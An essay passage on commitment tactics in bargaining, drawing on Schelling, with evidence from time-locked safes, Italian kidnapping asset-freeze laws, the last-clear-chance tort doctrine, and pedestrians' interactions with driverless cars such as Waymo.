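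It is hard to tell a deliberate deficiency from ordinary overspending. In June 2025 Axios reported, in *ICE's cash crisis deepens amid immigration crackdown* (2025), that the US Department of Homeland Security had asked for at least $2 billion more to last until the end of September, and that lawmakers thought it could run out of money as early as July. That summer Congress gave ICE, the department's immigration agency, $75 billion, according to testimony for the agency by Lyons (2026). Neither account shows that the department overspent to make Congress give it more money. The $75 billion was also so much larger than the request that the shortfall cannot explain most of it.

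### Protection against threats

The house buyer, the union leaders and the overspending agency all get concessions by ensuring that refusal would leave the other side worse off. People also give up options to protect themselves. A threat is useful only if its target can comply, so an extortionist has no reason to threaten someone who visibly can't.

A time lock protects a bank manager because he cannot open the vault early, even at gunpoint. Schelling gives other examples. Police officers carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, he can no longer drop the matter, so if he does this before speaking to the driver, it is too late for the driver to threaten him. A compulsory secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, so threatening them over their votes is pointless. Yale protected its instructors from pressure by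 not letting them change a grade once they had recorded it.

A limited agenda can also protect a negotiator from threats. If two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. Representatives with no authority to discuss other goods cannot offer a concession in return for dropping that threat.

These devices must be in place before the threat. An officer who has not yet filled in the ticket can still give way, and a robber who learns about the time lock only after drawing a gun has already taken most of the risk. When the protection works, the other side leaves without having to accept a painful bargain, so there is less danger of a stalemate.

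### Whether time locks prevent robberies

Betting shops in Victoria, Australia, used this kind of protection. They introduced time-locked cash boxes in late 1980, a limit of A$500 in each cash drawer in late 1981, and time locks on their main safes in late 1987, and they advertised the measures on notices at their entrances. *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) compares robberies of these shops with robberies of other businesses.

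| Armed robberies | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1983 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting shops | 40 | 47 | 20 | 11 | 28 | 14 |
| Banks | 35 | 44 | 40 | 104 | 129 | 61 |
| All commercial premises | 303 | 343 | 273 | 400 | 437 | 262 |

Robberies of betting shops fell by more than half in the year after the shops began using time-locked cash boxes, and stayed low while bank robberies rose. In the first half of 1989 there was one robbery, which netted A$5. Clarke and McGrath estimate that by the end of 1986 the boxes had saved about A$250,000 more than the A$360,000 they cost.

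The figures don't isolate the effect of the locks. The cash limit also left less to steal, which alone may have deterred robbers. The average amount stolen had already fallen by more than half in 1980, although the cash boxes arrived only late that year. Clarke and McGrath also cite a Florida study in which convenience stores with signs about such safes and limited cash were robbed as often as others. But they also report that fixed fares and locked safes on New York buses almost eliminated robberies of drivers.

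Pharmacies provide more recent evidence. In March 2023, Ontario's regulator decided to require every pharmacy to keep its narcotics in a safe that takes at least five minutes to open, and to put up signs about it. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Time-Delayed Safes* reports that robberies in Toronto fell by 82% between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. According to the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police, pharmacy robberies in British Columbia, which adopted a similar rule in 2015, fell from 36 in 2013/14 to two in 2016/17, and those in Calgary fell by 80% within months of Alberta's 2022 rule. In the United States, the pharmacy chain CVS Health reports a 70% decline in Indianapolis in *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes*.

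Large falls after similar rules in different places and years are unlikely to be a coincidence. But governments and companies tend to act when robberies are unusually common, so some decline would probably have followed anyway. In Peel, a region next to Toronto, robberies rose by 234% in 2021 and 400% in 2022, then fell by 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024, according to Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Crime Prevention Efforts Lead to Drop in Pharmacy Robberies* (2025). That left them 90% below their peak but still about 70% above their 2020 level. In Vancouver, the decline began a year before British Columbia's rule, which also required cameras and alarms.

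Some robbers may also move elsewhere. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) notes that pharmacies' share of Australian robberies fell over three years while service stations' share rose. Clarke found no such shift between banks and other premises in Victoria. A shop owner may not care where the robbers go, but a government deciding whether to require time locks should count robberies at other businesses too.

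The safes also work only if staff accept the wait, which they would often prefer to avoid. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy* reports that inspectors found pharmacies that used override codes, set the delay below five minutes, left the door open or kept drugs outside the safe. Some managers had falsely declared that they had a safe. Such pharmacies can benefit from the general belief that pharmacies have time locks, but robbers will eventually learn if the belief is false. Staff who know an override code are also as vulnerable as they would be without a time lock, because a robber can force them to enter the code.

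### What giving up an option costs

A time lock makes honest customers wait even when it deters robbers. If a robber comes anyway, the staff can't end the encounter quickly by handing over what he wants. The army without a bridge can't retreat from a flood, or from an enemy it has underestimated. Anyone considering a commitment should count the ordinary uses of the option they would give up, as well as its use in the dispute.

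The main danger in using a device to extract a concession is demanding more than the other side can give. If the seller in Schelling's example cannot accept less than $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that would have benefited both sides. Suppose the buyer would otherwise expect to settle at $18,000 and gain $2,000. With the bet, he gains $4,000 if the seller can accept $16,000 and nothing if she can't. He should make the bet only if he thinks the chance that she can accept $16,000 is better than even.

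Circumstances may also change after the buyer has made his commitment. If the house is worth $20,000 to him and another buyer offers $17,000, he would like to bid $17,500. Buying at that price would have gained him $2,500, but the forfeit turns this into a loss of $2,500, so he has to let the house go.

A bargainer can reduce these risks by leaving a way out, although the other side may push him towards it. Schelling observes that people often commit themselves to a principle, such as tying wages to the cost of living, because it is hard to seem immovable about an arbitrary figure like $2.07½. A principle can also be reinterpreted, so if the other side wants a concession, it can help by finding an interpretation that lets the bargainer give way without looking weak.

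It is safer to give up an option only while the other side could exploit it than to give it up permanently. A pharmacy's time-delay safe still opens, but too late for most robbers. Cortés kept the metal fittings from his ships, which left him able to build new ones, but building them would have taken too long to help the men who wanted to leave at once.

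## Becoming unreachable

Becoming unreachable can protect an agent from threats without removing any of its options. Someone who knows that his threat won't reach the agent gains nothing by committing to carry it out.

Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When a buyer and a seller meet face to face, whoever says the words first wins, because the other can only accept the offer or walk away. If they bargain by letter, the words bind the writer as soon as he signs, days before the other side can read them. The buyer may then commit to $16,000 on the same day the seller commits to $19,000, and there is no sale. But if the seller is travelling and the buyer knows that no mail can reach her, his letter can't deter her from signing her own, but hers can still deter him. He therefore has more reason to hold back. The seller has a similar advantage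 if the buyer knows she doesn't understand how he makes commitments.

### Sending without receiving

In another of Schelling's examples, two people have parachuted into unfamiliar country, each with a map, and must meet quickly to be rescued. Neither wants to walk far. With two working radios, they would argue about where to meet. But if one announces his position and says his transmitter works but his receiver doesn't, he can sit down and wait. The other can't make a counter-offer, and walking the whole way is better than missing the rescue.

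Schelling tried a related puzzle, without radios, on an informal sample of people. In it, one parachutist knew where the other was, but the other did not know where the first was. Most people in the ignorant role stayed put, and nearly everyone in the informed role walked all the way to the other parachutist.

People use one-way communication in ordinary disputes too. A wife arguing with her husband by telephone about where to have dinner can name a restaurant and hang up. A firm that hires a professional debt collector can send demands to its debtors without hearing their pleas or threats.

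### What unreachability wins in Chicken

In Chicken, if A can't see B and B knows this, B can't gain a first-mover advantage by throwing out the steering wheel, and the game again has its original three equilibria. A gets +1 if both expect B to swerve, −0.1 if both choose at random, and −1 if both expect A to swerve. A is no longer certain to lose 1, but still could if, for example, B's reputation for recklessness leads both to expect A to swerve.

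To be sure of the +1, A also needs a commitment that B can see, such as throwing out A's own wheel while B can still steer. Being unable to see B helps A only until the wheel is gone, by preventing B from deterring A by committing first. But commitments in bargaining are usually easier to reverse, so remaining unreachable helps to preserve them. If the wife stayed on the line, her husband might persuade her to change her mind.

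If nothing changes until both sides agree, one side can benefit from being unreachable without committing to anything. Schelling notes that a party who prefers the status quo can keep it by being unavailable to negotiate, and his simplest example is a man who turns off his hearing aid. A tenant whose old rent continues until she signs a new lease gains from every week her landlord can't find her. The game of Chicken has no such status quo, because the cars keep moving toward each other.

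### Cutting the channel in time

The target of a threat must cut off communication before the other side commits itself, and the other side must know that the target can't be reached. Schelling points out that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. But suppose a racketeer has already told his gang that he will burn $500 worth of a shopkeeper's stock unless she pays him $100. If he then finds that he can't reach her, he may burn the stock anyway to protect his reputation.

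Let q be the chance that he learns she is unreachable before he commits himself. If he learns in time, he doesn't make the threat and she loses nothing; otherwise she loses $500. Being unreachable costs her $500(1 − q) on average. She would pay $100 if he could reach her, so being unreachable is better only if q is above 80%. For a demand d and threatened damage h, q must be above 1 − d/h, so she has to be surer that he knows when the damage is larger relative to the demand.

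For this reason, Schelling writes that soldiers facing a riot should be strangers to the crowd and behave as if no message were getting through. They should keep moving, avoid eye contact and seem unable to tell one rioter from another. He cites the Detroit race riot of 1943, which state troops put down after the local police had failed. But outside troops differ from local police in other ways besides their contact with the crowd, so the case is weak evidence for his explanation.

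Kidnapping is harder to prevent this way because the victim's family rarely expects it and, once it has happened, wants to hear from the kidnapper. Schelling proposed, as "a perhaps impractical suggestion", a law under which the authorities would immediately confine all the victim's interested friends and relatives. Kidnappers would know in advance that they would have nobody to bargain with.

### Italy freezes families' assets

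As a milder measure, governments have tried to stop families from paying kidnappers. This takes away the family's option to pay, but the kidnapper can still reach them. It is still useful evidence because it tests whether kidnappers give up when they expect no useful reply.

Italy adopted such a law in 1991 (Corte Suprema di Cassazione, *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8*, 1991). A judge must freeze the assets of the victim, the victim's spouse and any relatives who live with them, and may freeze other people's assets that could go towards a ransom. Insurance against kidnapping is void, and Italians who buy cover for ransoms in Italy face one to three years in prison. Anyone who knows about a kidnapping and fails to report it faces up to three years.

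The law was public, so kidnappers could learn of it before they chose a victim. But payment was still possible. The law exempts people from punishment if they pay a ransom or stay silent for the sake of a close relative, and it lets prosecutors arrange controlled payments to gather evidence or catch the kidnappers.

Kidnapping did almost disappear from Italy, but the decline began well before the law. Barbieri and Mete's *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (2021) counts 688 kidnappings for ransom between 1968 and 2012. Of these, 511 took place from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year. There were 102 in the next ten years and few after that.

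Barbieri and Mete consider the law "a weak explanatory factor". They give more weight to political pressure, tougher policing and harsher prison conditions, and some to the attractions of the drugs trade. They also think it highly likely that families kept paying ransoms after 1991. Individual magistrates could already choose to freeze assets before 1991, which also makes it difficult to compare the years before and after the law.

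In January 1988, kidnappers from the ’Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, seized Cesare Casella. His family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers kept him and demanded more. A magistrate then froze the family's bank accounts, and attempts to make a second payment failed. Casella escaped in January 1990, after 743 days. The freeze came too late to deter this kidnapping, since the gang already had a hostage and a first payment.

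Other kidnappers got their money despite the law. According to The Independent's *Hostage freed*, kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. They had demanded ten billion lire and received five billion.

### Shorter and longer captivity

The law may also have changed how long kidnappers held their victims. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) covers 134 people who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. 14% of the cases date from 1990 or later, fewer than from the 1960s, 1970s or 1980s alone.

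Captivity lasted 57 days on average over the whole period. After the law, it tended to be either very short or very long, with the long cases averaging about 200 days. Detotto and colleagues found that kidnappings of four days or less became more common. Gangs and families probably hurried to settle before the authorities could freeze the family's assets. Families that missed that chance needed longer to collect money in secret.

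The statistical evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the main analysis, the law had no significant effect on the length of captivity. When Detotto and colleagues adjusted for a decades-long rise in the length of kidnappings, the law was associated with shorter captivity. Only about 17 of the 134 victims were taken after the law came into force. The data also leave out victims who died and unreported kidnappings, and a family that pays within a day or two has little need to tell the police.

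Five Italian senators proposed softening the law in *Modifica alle misure in materia di sequestri di persona* (Campus, Caruso and colleagues, 1996). They wrote that it had dangerously prolonged captivity in Sardinia and driven families away from the authorities. They said relatives had to negotiate in secret or through criminals, and risked having to borrow from loan sharks. They wanted judges to decide case by case whether to freeze assets. The senators were arguing for a change and offered no figures, but their account fits the longer kidnappings in the Sardinian data.

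Changes in criminal penalties make the law's effect still harder to isolate. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that more Italian kidnappings ended in death after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed when Italy later raised the penalty for murder. A policy that makes kidnapping less attractive can therefore increase the danger to people who are still kidnapped.

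### Refusing ransoms elsewhere

Colombia considered a similar freeze in 1992. Reported kidnappings had risen from 721 in 1988 to 1,714 in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombians Hope Bill Will Take Kidnaping Trade Hostage* (1992). Critics doubted that the government could enforce the bill, because 60% to 80% of kidnappings went unreported and the authorities can't freeze a family's assets if they don't know about the crime.

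The country's Constitutional Court raised a more basic objection in *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993). It held that the state could not criminalize reasonable steps people take to protect their own or someone else's life and liberty. The court considered even a ban on ransoms without criminal penalties unconstitutional, and as absurd as forbidding people to die or fall ill.

The United States has a policy of making no concessions to terrorists who take hostages, although it does not stop private parties from paying. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports that research in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. He explains that kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may want publicity more than money. They had some reason to doubt the policy,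 since in the 1980s the US government secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Jenkins concludes that arresting and punishing kidnappers matters more than the negotiating policy.

Other research suggests that refusing to pay does deter kidnappers. Brandt and Sandler, cited by Detotto and colleagues, estimated that each concession leads to two or three further kidnappings.

People already in captivity seem to do worse when their government refuses to bargain. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that Americans made up about a fifth of Western hostages taken since 2001 but almost half of the 90 whose captors murdered them. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that among hostages of jihadist groups, eight in ten from the European Union went free, compared with one in four Americans. Hostility towards the United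 States may explain some of this gap. The policy's benefits are harder to measure than its harms, because nobody can count the people whom kidnappers would have taken under a different policy.

### What the unreachable party misses

An unreachable party also misses concessions, warnings and corrections. If the firm can't hear a debtor's pleas, it may miss his explanation that he has already paid, or his offer to pay most of the money at once. The parachutist who claims to have no receiver may wait all night for a partner who can't walk to him because of a broken ankle.

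In Chicken, a driver who can't see the other car can't react if it is in trouble. Suppose both drivers expect B to swerve, but there is a 5% chance that B's steering has jammed. If A can't see B, A goes straight and expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. If A could see B, A would swerve when B's steering jammed and expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. Not seeing B halves A's expected payoff, but 0.45 is still better than the −1 A would get if B, knowing A could see, deliberately committed to going straight. Whether A is better off not seeing B therefore depends on whether A has more to fear from B's tactics or from an accident.

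Rivals with nuclear weapons have much to fear from accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following year, the two governments set up a direct link, the first "hotline". The link also gave each government a faster way to threaten the other, but being out of contact was too dangerous when either might need to explain a false alarm or an unauthorised launch.

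Schelling discusses a related proposal, President Eisenhower's "open skies" plan, under which each side would let the other inspect its territory from the air. The aim was to reduce the danger that one side would attack because it wrongly feared the other was about to. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a country might benefit from giving foreign spies immunity, since they might be the only people able to convince the enemy that the country was not preparing a surprise attack.

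People can sometimes block threats while still receiving warnings. Schelling mentions employers who rotate watchmen and police officers or assign them to random pairs. Someone who wants to bribe or threaten the officer on duty doesn't know in advance whom to approach, but the police station can still contact every officer.

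## Leaving the other side the last chance to avoid a collision

In 1842 an English court decided a dispute about a donkey whose owner had tied its front feet together and left it to graze on a public road about eight yards wide. A wagon came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with the driver some distance behind his three horses, and killed the donkey. The owner sued the driver's employer, and a jury awarded him 40 shillings.

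The employer asked for a new trial because the owner should never have left the donkey there. Under the rule of contributory negligence, which English courts followed at the time, a victim whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident could recover nothing. In 1809, a man who rode too fast into a pole that someone had left across a road had lost his case. But the judges in the donkey case, *Davies v Mann*, upheld the award. According to the judgment, which Whitney reproduces in *Davies v. Mann*, the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking proper care, even if the animal had no right to be on the road. Otherwise, the court said, a driver could justify running over a man asleep on the road.

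Later lawyers traced the "last clear chance" doctrine to the case, although Abraham and White note in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* that the judges did not state it. Under this doctrine, a careless victim can recover full damages if he could no longer escape the danger and the defendant could still have prevented the accident but carelessly failed to.

### From one loser to shared blame

The doctrine softened a harsh rule, but lawyers struggled to justify it. In 1885 the treatise writer Charles Beach complained that *Davies v Mann* practically abolished contributory negligence and urged courts to repudiate it. Others argued that whoever had the last opportunity to avoid an accident was its real cause, which is hard to defend when the accident required both parties to be careless. By 1908 the legal scholar Francis Bohlen had concluded that the doctrine was an arbitrary rule, which courts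 used when a defendant knew, or should have known, that the victim was helpless.

Most American states have since replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's damages by his share of the fault. If a jury thought the donkey's owner was 30% to blame, he would get 28 of his 40 shillings. Abraham and White report that most courts to consider the question under the new system have dropped last clear chance, because a jury can weigh the defendant's missed opportunity when it divides the blame.

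Courts dropped the last clear chance doctrine even in states where a victim who is more to blame than the defendant still gets nothing. Abraham and White suggest that keeping it there could have perversely let a victim who was 60% to blame recover all their damages, while one who was 40% to blame recovered only 60% of theirs.

The order of events still matters elsewhere in the law, though not consistently. In most states, an injured person who unreasonably ignores a doctor's advice can't recover damages for the extra harm, so the person with the last chance to prevent that harm bears all of it. But someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver is liable to the people the driver hurts, even though the driver had a later chance to avoid the accident. Abraham and White looked for a principle that would reconcile such rules and found none that persuaded them.

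### Creating the danger on purpose

Courts use the doctrine of last clear chance to assign blame after an accident. Schelling saw that a bargainer could use the same idea beforehand, by making a commitment that leaves the last clear chance to avoid a bad outcome with the other party "in a manner that he fully appreciates". If a driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other driver realises this, the other must yield to avoid a collision. Legislators can also use this tactic by attaching a measure the president dislikes to a bill at the end of a session, when there is no time to pass another version. The president must then accept the measure or lose the bill.

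Distance can create the commitment without any special device. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains how Gandhi's followers stopped trains by lying on the tracks and American civil rights protesters stopped bulldozers the same way. While a protester still has time to get up, the bulldozer's operator can keep going and expect him to move. Once the bulldozer is so close that it can stop faster than the protester can get out of its way, only the operator can prevent his death.

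In both defence and attack, the Greek commander Xenophon wanted the enemy to have the last chance to avoid a fight, which it could use only if it had somewhere to go. To deter an enemy, he placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine, so that the enemy had to decide whether there would be a battle. When he had to take a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape.

Schelling also suggests, not entirely seriously, that the right of way might go to the first driver to become visibly insured against every consequence of a crash. That driver would have no reason to avoid one, so the other would have to yield. The other driver couldn't buy the same policy in response, because no company would now sell it to him. A court that promises to compensate a careless person in full gives him a similar advantage.

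### What liability rules reward

Suppose the donkey's owner can keep it off the road at a cost of 2. If he doesn't, the driver can still avoid it by slowing down, which loses him time worth 5. If neither acts, the owner loses a donkey worth 20. The cheapest way to avoid a collision is for the owner to keep the donkey off the road, but once it is there, the driver should slow down.

The table compares two rules. Under the first, the driver pays whenever he hits a donkey he could have avoided. Under the second, he never pays if the donkey should not have been there.

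| | Driver always liable | Driver never liable |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's best choice | Leave the donkey out, at no cost | Keep the donkey in, at a cost of 2 |
| Driver's cost | 5 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 2 |
| Further cost if a donkey kept in gets out by accident | 5 | 20 |

If the driver is always liable, he slows down to avoid paying 20. The owner can rely on this, so he saves 2 by not keeping the donkey in, which costs the driver 5. If the driver is never liable, he has no financial reason to slow down. The owner therefore keeps the donkey in, but if the gate opens by accident, the driver lets a loss of 20 happen that he could have prevented for 5.

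If the donkey gets out a fraction e of the time despite the owner's precautions, the total cost is 2 + 20e when the driver is never liable and 5 when he always is. Never holding him liable is therefore cheaper if e is below 15%.

The economist Steven Shavell studied this problem in general in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell, 1983), which covers cases in which the victim acts first and cases in which the injurer does. The later party responds to what the earlier party has done, and the earlier party anticipates that response. Shavell's main result is that a liability rule produces the best behaviour if it leads the later party to act optimally when the earlier party did so, and only then.

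The words "only if" remove the reward for creating the danger. The driver must have no reason to go out of his way to save a careless owner's donkey. Letting the donkey die would be wasteful, but the driver never has to, because the owner foresees this and keeps the donkey in. The last clear chance doctrine violates the condition because it leads the driver to rescue a careless owner's donkey. Shavell warns that the result may fail in an important extension of the model. If donkeys can escape by accident, the condition can do harm, since an owner who has done his best will sometimes lose his donkey anyway.

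Dividing the damages only partly solves this problem. A driver who would have to pay half of the loss still prefers spending 5 on slowing down to paying 10, and he would slow down for any share above a quarter. Since no accident happens, there are no damages to divide, and the owner still saves 2 at the driver's expense. But if drivers sometimes fail to notice the donkey, the owner loses 10 in each accident. Keeping the donkey in is then worth the 2 it costs him if drivers would fail to notice it more than 20% of the time. With full compensation, he would never have an incentive to keep it in.

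Visscher (2008), in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim*, discusses a more direct remedy, which the economist Donald Wittman called marginal cost liability. Under this rule, the person who created the danger pays for the other side's extra precautions. If the owner had to pay the driver 5 for slowing down, he would rather spend 2 on keeping the donkey in. The driver would still have to pay for the donkey if he hit it, so he would slow down even if the donkey escaped by accident. But a driver who has lost a few minutes is unlikely to sue over them. Visscher doubts that the approach is practical and suggests comparative negligence where it is not.

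A fine for leaving animals on the road requires no lawsuit and keeps the driver's duty to slow down. If the authorities catch one stray donkey in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to outweigh the 2 the owner saves by leaving it there. To remove the reward for creating danger, the law has to penalise the danger itself. Damages alone can't do this when the tactic works, because the other side gives way and there is no injury to compensate.

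Punishing everyone who leaves the last chance to somebody else would also be unfair. Visscher distinguishes people who deliberately take too little care from those who have a momentary lapse and those, such as small children, who can hardly do better. Under Dutch law, a motorist is almost always liable for all the losses of a pedestrian or cyclist under fourteen, and for at least half the losses of an older one. Visscher argues that requiring motorists to allow for adults' avoidable mistakes encourages those adults to take less care and forces motorists to take more. His model assumes that money can fully compensate the victim. That assumption is reasonable when the loss is a donkey, but a pedestrian who might die has a strong reason to be careful whatever the liability rule.

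### What a pedestrian can tell about a driver

Pedestrians use this tactic every day. Schelling observes that people cross busy streets against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them. This works as long as the driver can still stop and would hate to cause a crash, even though a crash would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver.

The pedestrian needs to know that the driver has seen her, and many people think they can tell by making eye contact. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) asked people online whether they try to make eye contact with drivers when crossing, and 66% said they do. They then showed 180 people photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 metres, in nine kinds of light, and asked where the driver was looking. "I can't see" made up 91% of the answers at 15 metres and 60% at 5 metres. When people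 thought they could see, they were right only about 60% of the time.

A pedestrian who waited to see the driver's eyes would usually see them too late. At 25 miles an hour a car covers about 11 metres a second, so if the driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard, the car needs roughly 26 metres to stop. AlAdawy and colleagues calculate that at this speed more than 99% of pedestrians would start to cross before they could see the driver's gaze, and conclude that pedestrians must rely on how the car moves. A photograph on a screen differs from a real street, but the gap between the two distances is large.

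Drivers can see pedestrians more easily than pedestrians can see drivers. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment in which significantly more drivers stopped for a pedestrian who looked them in the eye than for one who looked above their heads. This suggests that a pedestrian who wants to leave the driver the last chance to avoid a collision would do better to look at the driver than to look away as if she hadn't noticed the car.

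This behaviour is also hard to predict from the payoffs. Kalantari, Yang and Lee (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, connected a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and had 32 pairs of people meet at crossings without traffic lights. The pairs behaved very differently from one another, and conventional equilibrium predictions fit their behaviour poorly. A model based on research into how people actually play games had 70% less prediction error than a baseline model at marked crossings and 67% less at unmarked ones. A pedestrian who steps into the road therefore can't rely on the driver to stop just because stopping is the driver's best reply.

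### Cars that always stop

Relying on a car to stop would be much safer for a pedestrian if the car always stopped for people. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians will take advantage of such cars, and Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes his reasoning. A person deciding whether to cross in front of a human driver has to consider that the driver may be distracted or may refuse to yield. If she knows that a driverless car will stop, she can cross whenever she likes, even when the car has the right of way.

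Millard-Ball outlines three possible results. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Governments might respond with fences, fines for crossing illegally and rules that make pedestrians liable for accidents. Or people might keep driving themselves because a human driver would get through town faster. Fines would work like the penalty for stray donkeys, since they punish pedestrians who make a car stop.

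To exploit a driverless car, a pedestrian has to recognise it as driverless. People in the photograph experiment could rarely tell from 30 metres whether anyone was at the wheel, so the car would need distinctive markings or equipment. Some people might also hesitate to step in front of it. In one earlier study that AlAdawy and colleagues describe, many participants said they would not cross in front of a car with no driver, because nobody could confirm having seen them.

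Engineers call the resulting standstill the "freezing robot problem". *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) proposes solving it with a car that does not always yield. The solution uses a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian repeatedly choose whether to give way as they approach each other. To lose less time, the car accepts either a very small risk of a collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian.

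The risk of a car passing uncomfortably close can be enough to discourage pedestrians from crossing in front of it. Suppose crossing now would save a pedestrian 10 seconds, and she dislikes a close pass as much as a 40-second wait. She should wait if the chance of a close pass is above a quarter. A tiny chance of a collision would have the same effect, because a collision would be so much worse, but few people would want a car that deliberately took that chance. Schelling notes a similar difficulty with tanks facing rioters. The rioters may not believe that the crew would run people over, so a mildly electric bumper protects the tank better.

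Soni and Fox tested their approach with a real automated vehicle and human participants, under safety restrictions. Sequential Chicken fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well. The participants acted as if a collision would be no worse than a fairly short delay, which suggests that they were also trying to protect their personal space. Participants who trusted the experimenters to keep them safe may have feared the car less than pedestrians on an ordinary street would, so this estimate may not apply there.

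### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

The robotaxi company Waymo has made its cars less ready to give way. In the WUKY public radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that the early cars were extremely deferential and would always let the other car go when both reached a four-way stop together. By late 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco that arrived first was more likely to take its turn.

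Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said the cars had to be "confidently assertive" for Waymo to expand in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The article also describes a man at a crosswalk who was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

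These reports support part of Millard-Ball's argument. Other drivers could go ahead of a car that always yielded, and its operator decided that this put the car at too great a disadvantage. But the reports don't show how often people exploited the cars on purpose, or whether pedestrians did so as much as drivers. The company's explanation would also make sense if the cars had been too slow to take their turn among people who weren't trying to exploit them.

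A car that moves off promptly leaves the other driver the last chance to stop, but it may still be unwilling to risk a crash if he keeps going. On 6 November 2026, California police were holding back traffic on a freeway to clear debris when a Waymo edged towards an opening near their patrol cars. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the officers closed the gap and the Waymo went back into line. One encounter with the police is weak evidence of how the cars treat other people, but a driver who saw the video might conclude that blocking a Waymo works.

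The effect of more assertive software on safety is also unclear. According to WUKY, Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. These figures compare its cars with human drivers, so they don't isolate the effect of the more assertive software. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

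### When nobody takes the last chance

Leaving the last chance to someone else is dangerous if he doesn't notice he has it. The wagon driver in *Davies v Mann* was walking or riding behind his horses, and the donkey's owner had no way to warn him. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a driverless car would have stopped in time. In August 2026 a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk, and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. Her father thought the car had nearly run her over, while the company said it would not have hit her (Maxwell 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk*).

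The other party may also notice but be unable to stop. A driver travelling at 25 miles an hour probably can't stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. Rain, worn brakes or a heavy load would increase the stopping distance, and the pedestrian can't judge any of these well from the kerb.

In the donkey example, an owner who would get no compensation saves 2 by leaving the animal out and loses 20 if the driver hits it. Leaving it out is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 10%, the same threshold as for throwing out the wheel in Chicken. A pedestrian saves a few seconds and risks her life, so she needs to be far more certain that the driver will stop.

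Each side may think that it has left the last chance to the other. For example, a driver may speed up to make a pedestrian wait just as she steps into the road, looking at her phone to make him stop. Each may expect the other to give way until it is too late for either to do so. Schelling points out that a threat can't deter someone who has already committed himself, and only makes the disaster certain. A pedestrian who stays ready to step back puts less pressure on the driver, but she can still save herself if he doesn't slow down.

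## Refusing to look at the other side's offer or payoffs

In a negotiation, whoever replies to a final demand has the last chance to prevent a breakdown. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree how to divide it. One sends a demand that she can't change, and the other reads it before replying. If she demands $95, he must choose between $5 and nothing, so she can expect him to take the $5. He may do better by telling her, before she decides what to demand, that he won't read it.

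A negotiator can also refuse to learn how her own offer would affect the other side. For example, two business partners might have to divide up an urgent job while one is out. The one in the office could phone to ask which tasks the other dislikes. If she doesn't, she can take the tasks she prefers and say later that she didn't know. This kind of refusal changes how harshly the other side judges the offer, whereas refusing to read a demand changes what the other side asks for.

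### Turning a demand into a simultaneous choice

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) analysed and tested the refusal to read a demand. In their game, A demands a whole number of points from 0 to 100, and then B does the same. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

If B sees A's demand, B's best reply is to ask for whatever is left. A expects this and demands 99 or 100, which leaves B with 1 point at most. But if A knows that B won't see the demand, A can no longer count on B to ask only for what is left. Each has to choose without knowing the other's number, as if they chose simultaneously.

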